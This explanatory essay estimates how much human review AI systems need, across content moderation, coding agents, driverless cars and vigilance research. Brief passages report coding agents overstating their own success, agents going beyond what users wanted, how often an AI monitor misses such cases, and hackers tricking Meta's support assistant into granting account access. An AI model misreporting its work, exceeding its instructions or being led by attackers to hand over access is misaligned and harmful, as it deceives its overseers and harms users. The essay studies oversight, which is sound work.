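For TikTok, lower costs seem to be an important part of the explanation. Its reported accuracy rose only from 99.12% in late 2024 to 99.2% in early 2025, shortly before or during its largest reduction in moderators. TikTok may have extended equally accurate software to more posts, which would also reduce the need for people. But Israel reports that TikTok and Meta are moving part of the work to cheaper countries. Moving a job from Dublin to a cheaper city lowers the wage bill, but somebody still has to do the job, so the move isn't evidence that moderation needs fewer people.

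### The long tail of moderation

The cases that remain difficult often depend on context. The same video of an attack can be terrorist propaganda on one account and news reporting on another. A slur can be an insult, a quotation or a joke between friends. The reviewer may be able to decide by looking at the account's earlier posts, but then the review takes several minutes instead of 30 seconds.

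A harmless word can become a code word for drugs within weeks. Meta says its new systems adapt quickly to code words, emoji and regional slang. If they do, catching errors caused by new slang could take fewer people than before, although somebody still has to notice when the software has misclassified a term.

Some users also try to defeat the software. Drug sellers and scammers keep changing their wording and images until something gets through, whereas road crews don't arrange cones to confuse driverless cars. Fixing one error therefore encourages these users to look for another, and the error rate can rise again even if the software stays the same. Language models may also introduce new weaknesses. Hutchinson reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI assistant for account support into giving them access.

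Errors can also come in batches. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. A jump like that could cause a surge of appeals, like the surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

Moderation is especially weak in small languages because companies often have few or no people who can check the software's work. In 2024 TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Under the new EU template, X reported the accuracy of its software in only 7 of the EU's 24 official languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its previous tools covered about 80 languages.

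The average can improve even if moderation gets worse in these languages. Suppose 95% of human mistakes occur in large languages and 5% in small ones. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than humans in the large languages and 120% more in the small ones, the total still falls by 13%, the same improvement that Meta reported. So Meta's employees could be right even if its test results are accurate.

Small languages also need a lot of moderators for the number of posts they produce. If a language produces 60 flagged posts an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, the load is 0.5 and the language needs three seats, like the fleet of 100 cars described earlier. Ten such languages would need 30 seats, compared with 10 for a single team that could read them all. A platform needs only one seat per language if it hides suspicious posts until a moderator is free, but covering that seat around the clock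 still takes about five employees. Machine translation would let one team handle all ten languages, though a translation can lose the slang or double meaning that made the post difficult to judge.

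## How much human review do coding agents need?

A moderator can often judge a post in 30 seconds, but a programmer may need half an hour or more to check one change to a program. Many software companies also have a person read every change before release, which makes the flag rate 100%. A coding agent, an AI system that plans a programming task, writes the code and runs it, can therefore create a lot of review work even if it rarely makes mistakes.

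AI already writes a large volume of code. It generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, AI generated over 80% of the code merged by May 2026, and engineers' output per quarter had risen eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*.

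### Where people check an agent's work

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program that charges some customers twice. The agent may ask permission before taking actions that could do damage, such as deleting a file or running a command on the live payment system. The programmer in charge can also interrupt the agent, for example to point out that it is looking in the wrong part of the program. When the agent finishes, a reviewer reads the change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. If an error gets past the reviewer, somebody has to repair the program after release and perhaps refund customers.

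Approving actions is the quickest of these checks, but it is a poor test of whether the code is right. An agent can write a wrong billing rule without doing anything that needs permission. Most permission requests are also routine. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of them. If an agent asks 60 times an hour and each answer takes 10 seconds, the programmer spends 10 minutes of every hour answering and says yes about 56 times. The four refusals may be worth that time if one of them prevents the loss of a database, although constant approving can also dull a person's attention.

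Companies have tried to reduce the number of permission requests. One method is a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can act freely because it cannot reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut requests by 84% in the company's own use. Another method is to let a second AI model decide which actions to block. In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

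People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which takes fewer clicks but works only if someone is watching.

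A late correction can be expensive even when it takes little human time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That is almost $1,000 an hour if spread evenly over 24 hours, so a group of agents that went in the wrong direction overnight could waste several thousand dollars before anyone checked.

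### How much work agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The average covers very different kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

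These success rates matter for staffing because a person has to check every result to find the failures. The next table assumes that each task would take a person three hours, that the checker catches every failure, and that a person then does each failed task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Human time per task with a 30-minute check | Human time per task with a 60-minute check |
|---|---|---|
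| 79% | 68 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 46% | 127 minutes | 157 minutes |
| 25% | 165 minutes | 195 minutes |

On a three-hour task, an agent with a 79% success rate saves more than 60% of the person's time if checking its work takes 30 minutes. With a 25% success rate, it saves only 8% of the time, and if the check takes an hour, the person would have been quicker without the agent. Delegating saves time only if the check takes less than the success rate multiplied by the time the person would have needed. At a 25% success rate, that limit is 45 minutes for this task. The calculation somewhat underestimates the time saved, since a failed attempt often contains code that the person can use.

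Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved". This is compatible with AI generating 75% of the code, because an agent can write every line of a change after a person has corrected its course. People may also have reviewed the remaining 12% of changes without steering the AI or contributing to the work.

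A third measure is whether the finished code is good enough to keep. The coding company Cognition designed its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for the software, would merge AI-written changes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. Cognition chose the tasks, so the score doesn't predict how often a company would accept the model's everyday work, but it suggests that reviewers would still need to reject many changes.

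### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the AI's time horizon, which is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

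METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a human. The agent may finish much sooner, and the figure does not mean that it can run unsupervised for 27 hours.

A 50% success rate is useful for comparing models because the curve of success rate against task length is easiest to estimate there, but it is far too low for unchecked work. If a company gave an agent ten tasks of the length it completes half the time and released all the results, about five would be broken. A reviewer could pick out the five that work, but would have to check all ten.

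A manager who wants to skip a check needs to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% or 99.9% of the time. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple estimate that treats an agent's failures like radioactive decay, with the same chance of failure in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. This would make sense if a long task consists of many small steps and the agent has to get all of them right.

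Under this model, if T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

With a 27-hour horizon, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 54-hour one. Its chance of failing in any given hour of work is about 2.5%. Turning the formula around gives the longest task the agent can complete with a required success rate p:

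t = T × ln(1/p) ÷ ln 2

| Required success rate | Longest task with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

Each nine of reliability after the first therefore shortens the task an agent can do by a factor of about ten. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. If both the trend and this model of reliability held, an agent that can do a 23-minute task with 99% reliability today could do a four-hour task with 99% reliability in a year, and with 99.9% reliability in two years.

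By the same formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has an 81% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If a programmer checks the work every two hours and corrects any errors, each two-hour stretch has a 95% chance of going well. The agent makes just as many initial mistakes, but the programmer corrects them before it builds up to six more hours of work on them. Whether this saves human time depends on how quickly the programmer can judge a half-finished task.

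### Does the constant failure rate fit METR's data?

METR also estimates the task length at which each AI succeeds 80% of the time, so Ord's model can be compared with results at a higher success rate. The next table uses METR's original estimates for three leading AI models from 2025.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
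| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The formula works fairly well for the oldest model, but its prediction for the newest is more than three times too high. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. A company that needed reliable results would have seen much less improvement than it would have expected from the headline 50% figure.

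The estimates are uncertain. METR's range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. But even the bottom of that range would give a predicted 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, longer than METR's 80% estimate of 27 minutes.

The gap probably exists because tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent lacks a skill that one task in ten requires. It will fail those tasks even if they take a person only five minutes, so its success rate can't exceed 90%, and it won't reach 99% however short the tasks are. The constant-failure model leaves out such differences, so it predicts near-perfect results on any sufficiently short task.

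If the best models of November 2026 followed the same pattern as Claude Opus 4.5, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to about 2.5 hours at 80%, not the 8.7 hours in the earlier table. The estimates of 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9% would then also be too optimistic. However, a few faulty test tasks can make an AI look less reliable than it is, especially at high success rates. An agent would have to complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure before an evaluator could be 95% confident that it was 99.9% reliable, so a few hundred tasks are too few to measure that level.

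OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the horizon is even shorter for everyday work. Under Ord's model, an agent with METR's 27-hour horizon should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth as long. The two results come from different tasks and possibly different models. METR's tasks also had checkable answers, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or depend on unwritten knowledge. A company's success rate on its own work is therefore a much better guide to staffing than a published horizon.

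### Why reading code can take as long as writing it

In the billing example, the agent might decide to ignore any payment with the same customer and amount as another payment in the past minute. The new code could be ten lines long and work exactly as the agent intended. But a customer who deliberately bought two identical concert tickets within a minute would pay for only one.

A reviewer can read the ten lines in a minute, but nothing in them looks wrong. To find the error, they have to know how customers behave and what the shop has promised them. They may also have to check which other parts of the program use the new rule, whether refunds go through it, and what happens if two payments arrive at the same instant. Most of the time goes into understanding the problem, which the person who wrote the code would also have had to do.

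*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), a study of code review at Microsoft, found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the code and the reason for the change. Those reviewers could ask the colleague who wrote the code why they had made the change. A coding agent can explain its change too, but its explanation may be wrong in the same way as the code.

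Reviewers can't safely rely on an agent's own report of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. The agents achieved at most 15% of that technique's performance gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". A reviewer who relied on the agents' summaries could have accepted work that was far from finished.

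The size of a change also matters. In a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised reviewers to go no faster than about 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Agents can easily produce more code than an engineer can review within those limits. The newsletter AI Fire described an OpenAI product for which agents wrote all the code, about one million lines in five months. The team merged 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. That is roughly 670 lines per change and 2,300 lines per engineer per day, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at SmartBear's maximum recommended speed.

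According to *Harness engineering* (2026), OpenAI's own account, the company's engineers handed almost all review of their coding agents' work to other agents and did not require a person to approve each change. As a result, for a time the team had to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor code that the agents had left behind.

### Evidence that review has become a bottleneck

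The software analytics company Faros AI compared teams that used AI heavily with teams that used it less, drawing on data from more than 10,000 developers. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), it reported these differences for the heavy users:

- They merged 98% more changes.
- The average change was 154% larger.
- Review took 91% longer.
- The number of bugs per developer was 9% higher.

These are correlations, so AI may not have caused all of the differences. The review time probably also includes the hours before anyone opened a change. But the pattern matches what the load formula predicts when V and h rise together and the number of reviewers stays the same. By October 2026, Hale (2026) was calling review "the next bottleneck" in *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

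*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 changes that people had made with Claude Code and submitted to public projects run by volunteers. The maintainers accepted 84% of the changes, and about 55% of those were merged without further modification, so only about 46% of all submissions were usable as submitted. Agents have improved since then, but an acceptance rate still understates the work of reviewing. A change sent back twice for corrections has to be read three times, yet it counts as one acceptance.

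AI-written changes may also contain more problems for reviewers to find. CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) examined 470 changes to public projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues per change in those written with AI's help as in the others. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, so it has an interest in that result, and an issue can be as minor as a confusing name. Security flaws are more serious. In 2025, the security company Veracode found that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time (reported in Blake, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, 2026). Veracode did not test Google's code, and it used tasks that invite known security mistakes, so the 55% doesn't apply to code in general. Reviewers can easily miss such mistakes because the program otherwise works normally.

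### How much review a team needs when its output triples

Suppose a team of ten programmers completes ten changes a day and a colleague spends 30 minutes reviewing each one. Each programmer has six productive hours a day, so the team has 60 and spends 5 of them on review. The team then starts using agents and triples its output.

| Situation | Changes per day | Human reading per change | Reviewer-hours per day | Share of the team's time |
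|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 8% |
| Output triples | 30 | 30 minutes | 15 | 25% |
| Changes also take 50% longer to review | 30 | 45 minutes | 22.5 | 38% |
| The programmer in charge also reads each change | 30 | 90 minutes | 45 | 75% |

Code written by an agent takes extra review time that is easy to overlook. Programmers who wrote their own code already understood it when they asked a colleague for a review. If an agent wrote it, the programmer in charge also has to read it carefully, or the colleague will be the first person to do so. Two people then need time to read and understand each change, whereas before, one of them understood it from having written it.

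The programmers have only 15 hours a day left for everything else. If they spend 30 minutes per change describing the task and steering the agent, that fills the 15 hours. The team cannot handle more than 30 changes a day without reading less carefully, however fast its agents become. If the agents produced 60 changes a day, the backlog would grow by 30 changes a day.

This calculation also assumes that any of the ten programmers can review any change. Suppose six of the 30 changes affect payments, and only two programmers know the payment code well enough to review them. Each must then spend 2.25 hours a day on payment changes alone. If one goes on vacation, the other needs 4.5 hours a day, and payment changes will be delayed even though the rest of the team has as much time for review as usual.

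As in the earlier example of rushed reviews, repairs can use up the time saved by reading less. If the second reviewer stops reading, the team saves 22.5 hours a day. But if that reviewer had been catching errors that everyone else missed in 15% of the changes, or 4.5 changes a day, repairs at five hours each would take up all the time saved. The errors would also harm customers, and for a billing program that harm could matter more than the programmers' hours.

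A better option is to vary the number of readers with the risk. A team could require two readers for changes to payment or password code but only one for changes to an internal report. If half of the 30 changes need only one reader, the team saves 11.25 hours a day. But someone has to decide which changes are low-risk, and an agent's change might look harmless but affect a critical part of the program.

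### What AI code reviewers catch and miss

Many companies now have an AI model read each change before or alongside a person. Anthropic introduced such a tool in *Code Review for Claude Code* (2026), after the amount of code per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, the same tripling as in the example. The tool runs several agents in parallel to look for errors, filters out false alarms, and ranks the remaining findings by severity. It leaves the decision to approve a change to a person.

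The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the AI review tool. Human reviewers may have been skimming many of the changes before, or the AI may comment on things a person would have let pass. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, which counts against the second explanation, although a correct comment can still be unimportant.

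The tool found issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, compared with 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. A tired person is most likely to skim large changes, so an AI reviewer may help most with those.

AI review costs money and creates some extra work. Anthropic put the average price at $15 to $25 per review, so the team with 30 changes a day would pay $450 to $750 a day, about the cost of five to eight hours of programmer time at $100 an hour. If a programmer also spends four minutes on each finding, a large change with 7.5 findings takes another half hour. That work is worthwhile if the findings are real errors, but AI review can improve the code while making changes take longer to handle.

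An AI reviewer that raises few false alarms may still miss many errors. The benchmark *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews of 350 real code changes with the problems that human reviewers raised. Eight leading models found only 15% to 31% of those problems when they saw just the changed lines. Some of the missed problems were probably matters of taste, and newer models may do better. But human reviewers know things that the changed lines don't show, for example that customers sometimes buy two identical tickets. An AI reviewer with the same background as the agent that wrote the code can easily share its wrong assumptions, which limits how far a second AI can replace a person.

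### When tests make checking cheap

A person doesn't have to read code if there is a quicker way to see whether it works. Programmers write automated tests, which run the program with particular inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A good set of tests can check a change in minutes and takes almost no effort to run again.

Tests work best when somebody can define success precisely in advance. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, tests can compare its output with the old version's on any input and measure its speed. Moving old code to a new system is similar, because the program should behave exactly as before. The Decoder reported that Google's agents and developers completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

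The largest of these jobs would be impractical to check without tests. PulseAugur reported that an AI model had migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a single day. Even if it had changed only one line in a hundred, reading the changes at 500 lines an hour would take 1,000 hours. According to the same report, an AI model fixed more than 800 errors in an API, an interface through which programs exchange data, and cut the error rate by a factor of 1,000. An engineer can confirm a drop like that from the system's records without studying every fix.

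For ordinary changes, passing the tests is a much weaker sign of quality, because tests catch only the problems they were written to check for. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three public projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes. Some broke other parts of the program, and some did not meet the project's standards for code quality. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025, and maintainers also reject some human-written changes that pass the tests, so the rejection rate does not measure how often AI code is wrong.

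The tests are also less useful if the agent writes them. In the billing example, an agent that treats two identical payments as a mistake will write a test confirming that the program ignores the second one. The test will pass and the customer will still get a free ticket. A programmer can avoid this by writing down the important cases before the agent starts and preventing the agent from changing them. Ten such cases might take 20 minutes to write and 5 to check against the shop's rules, less than the 45 minutes the reviewer would have spent on a single change. The team can reuse them for every later change to the billing program.

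## How well do people catch rare errors?

Even when a person reads every change or watches every car, some errors get through. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors put before a checker that the checker catches. If a checker sees every case, the error rate after checking is:

final error rate = e × (1 − d) + errors the checker introduces

Suppose engineers cut the AI's residual error rate, e, from 1% to 0.1%. Errors are now so rare that the checkers become less alert, and d falls from 0.9 to 0.6. At 30 seconds per check, and ignoring any errors the checkers introduce, a million cases give these results:

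| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the checkers catch | 9,000 | 600 |
| Errors that remain | 1,000 | 400 |
| Checking time per error caught | 56 minutes | 14 hours |

The AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the final error rate falls by a factor of only 2.5, from 0.1% to 0.04%. The checkers work as many hours as before, so each error they catch takes 15 times as much labor.

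These values of d are invented. Experiments support the general pattern, but their results differ on how far d falls and in which kinds of work.

### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps, once a second. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Short breaks restored their performance.

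The jumps in Mackworth's experiment were over in an instant, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one. A safety driver in a test car faces a similar problem. Someone reviewing a post or a code change can look at it for as long as they like, so a different kind of experiment is more relevant to them.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how often people miss rare targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's team suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of pictures without targets.

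Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools in 1,400 pictures and gave half of the participants a key to correct their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% of the pictures did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

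An undo button for answers would be very easy to add, but it seems to help mainly with fast, simple searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work in which the option to correct an answer did not help with harder searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 60 people that mind wandering was the main reason for missing rare targets.

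In a long tail of errors, the rarity of each kind also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If those figures applied to AI errors, removing the common errors would reduce the total number of errors much more than the number people miss. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors a day, half of common kinds and half of very rare kinds. Checkers would miss 40 of the common errors and 365 of the rare ones. If engineers eliminated every common error, the AI would make half as many errors, but checkers would still miss 365 a day, down from 405.

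### Do trained professionals do better?

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read just the 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in its daily work were found by all six.

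The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study and no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this should have made the radiologists less careful. If so, the true effect of rarity would be larger than the measured one.

Other studies of medical images have found no such effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology experiment from 2003 in which readers' accuracy did not change significantly when disease was rare. They point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, compared with under three seconds per picture in their own experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no increase in misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

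Training alone doesn't seem to protect people much from missing rare targets. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when they made up half the cases. There was no clear difference between forensic science trainees and novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rarity also affects American airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

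So d probably falls most when checkers work quickly and the errors are hard to see. It is much less certain how far d falls for an AI that errs once in 10,000 cases, because the target in the hospital study was about 100 times as common.

### When the AI is usually right

People who check an AI's work start with its answer, which is usually correct. People tend to monitor a reliable system less closely (automation complacency) and to accept its recommendations despite evidence against them (automation bias).

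*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were too. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones. Accuracy fell this much even though almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

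Wrong advice can also cause errors that people would not make alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether a sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. When the AI gave wrong advice, they misjudged about a third of the samples, while people without advice misjudged 4% of the same kind of sample. A warning that the AI could be wrong made little difference at first but helped more in the second phase.

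Checkers could avoid this bias by reaching their own answer before seeing the AI's. That might add little time for a short post, but for a code change it could mean doing the programming task twice.

Recent studies of AI agents have found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and still felt confident. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

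A better display may not help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the steps of an agent that operates a computer missed small but important errors. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that judged its checkers by speed or confidence would have concluded that their detection rate had improved.

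Larger mistakes are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. If engineers remove an AI's most obvious mistakes first, d could therefore fall even if the checkers stay just as attentive.

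### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

Uber had restricted the software's ability to brake hard, because false alarms could have made the car drive erratically. The company relied on the driver to react in an emergency. She was looking down toward her phone and looked up about one second before the crash, when the car was roughly 60 feet away.

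The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the driver's phone distracted her from watching the road. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one.

A single crash can't show how often safety drivers stop paying attention, and many people would not have looked at the phone. But Uber had given one person a job in which nothing happened for long periods and a lapse of a few seconds could be fatal. Having people watch for rare errors is therefore unreliable as well as expensive. An alert when the sensors first detected something the software couldn't classify might have given the driver several seconds to react, but too many false alerts would have taught drivers to ignore them.

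### How checkers lose their skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" describes a problem that develops more slowly. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave people the parts that are too hard to automate, but people learn to handle hard cases partly by doing routine ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' summary, automation turns people into supervisors while reducing the experience they need to step in when it fails.

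A programmer who writes billing code every week learns where it tends to break. After a year of only approving an agent's changes, they may be slower to recognize a subtle error and less able to fix it. One person Dissanayake's team interviewed already described their coding skills as "getting rusty".

One of the few direct measurements comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centers that had introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centers began using AI and 22.4% afterwards. Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

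Extra attention can't quickly make up for lost skill. An alarm can make a bored driver look up, but it won't restore the skill lost in a year without practice. Checkers may keep some of their skill by regularly working without the AI. Half a day a month takes about 2.5% of a full-time employee's hours, so a company with 100 checkers would need two or three more to cover those hours.

### When the checker makes the mistake

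A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. A remote agent then introduced an error by telling the car that the bus did not have active signals. According to the NTSB, it was daylight and the weather was clear.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked a U.S. driver's license or had received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo lets only its overseas staff work with just a foreign license. The delay for Waymo's American agents averages only 150 milliseconds, although it may have been longer that morning. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

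All seven companies that Markey questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. But to reject advice, the software needs independent evidence that the advice is wrong, and a car often requests help because its software can't determine with confidence what to do. This safeguard may therefore be weakest when the car most needs help.

As software improves, the people checking it can end up introducing more errors than they correct. Suppose cars send agents 1,000 requests to confirm the software's judgment, which is wrong in 10 cases. The agents correct 8 of these errors but wrongly overrule the software in 5 other cases, so errors fall from 10 to 7. If better software is wrong in only 2 cases and the agents perform as before, they correct one or two errors but still introduce about 5, which leaves more errors than if the cars had sent no requests.

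A second agent could review only the answers that contradict the software. In the first version of this example, agents overrule the software 13 times in 1,000 requests, so this would add just 1.3% to the number of answers. A second review could prevent many of the introduced errors, but it wouldn't catch cases where an agent wrongly agrees with the software.

### What the remedies cost in staff

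The next table shows how many people each remedy would require for work that now takes 100. It assumes that every check takes the same time and that people rest during breaks instead of doing other work.

| Remedy | People needed |
|---|---|
| Test errors equal to 3% of the workload | 103 |
| Test cases equal to 40% of the workload | 140 |
| A ten-minute break after every 40 minutes | 125 |
| A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes | 150 |
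| Two reviewers for every case | 200, plus people to settle disagreements |
| Answering requests instead of watching one car each | 1 |

The last row uses the earlier example in which ten seats are enough to answer the requests from 1,000 cars.

Planted test errors are the best way to measure d, because the company knows which cases are wrong. Airports do this with software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of 1–4% of bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the fake item. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who did better on the tests were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But the screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than for the projected images, so planted errors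 can make d look too high.

Measuring d would take much longer with real errors than with planted ones. If one post in 1,000 contained a real error, a moderator who reviews 720 posts a day would need about 139 working days to see 100 errors, and nobody would know which ones the moderator had missed. If 3% of the posts were planted errors, the moderator would see 100 of them in about five days. If the moderator caught 60 of those, d would probably be between 50% and 70%.

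Raising d may take many more test cases than measuring it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, and only one worked. They inserted bursts of pictures, half of which contained a target, and told people whether they had been right. According to Chen and Howe, this took 400 extra pictures for every 1,000 real ones. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

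Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by scattering 50 test pictures among 250 real ones, but mostly for targets that resembled the planted ones. This is a serious weakness when there are many kinds of rare error, because a company can only plant the kinds it already knows about.

Changing the mix of test cases may take less work than adding more cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label images of blood cells. Of the images they had to label, 20% showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the test images showed cancer than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

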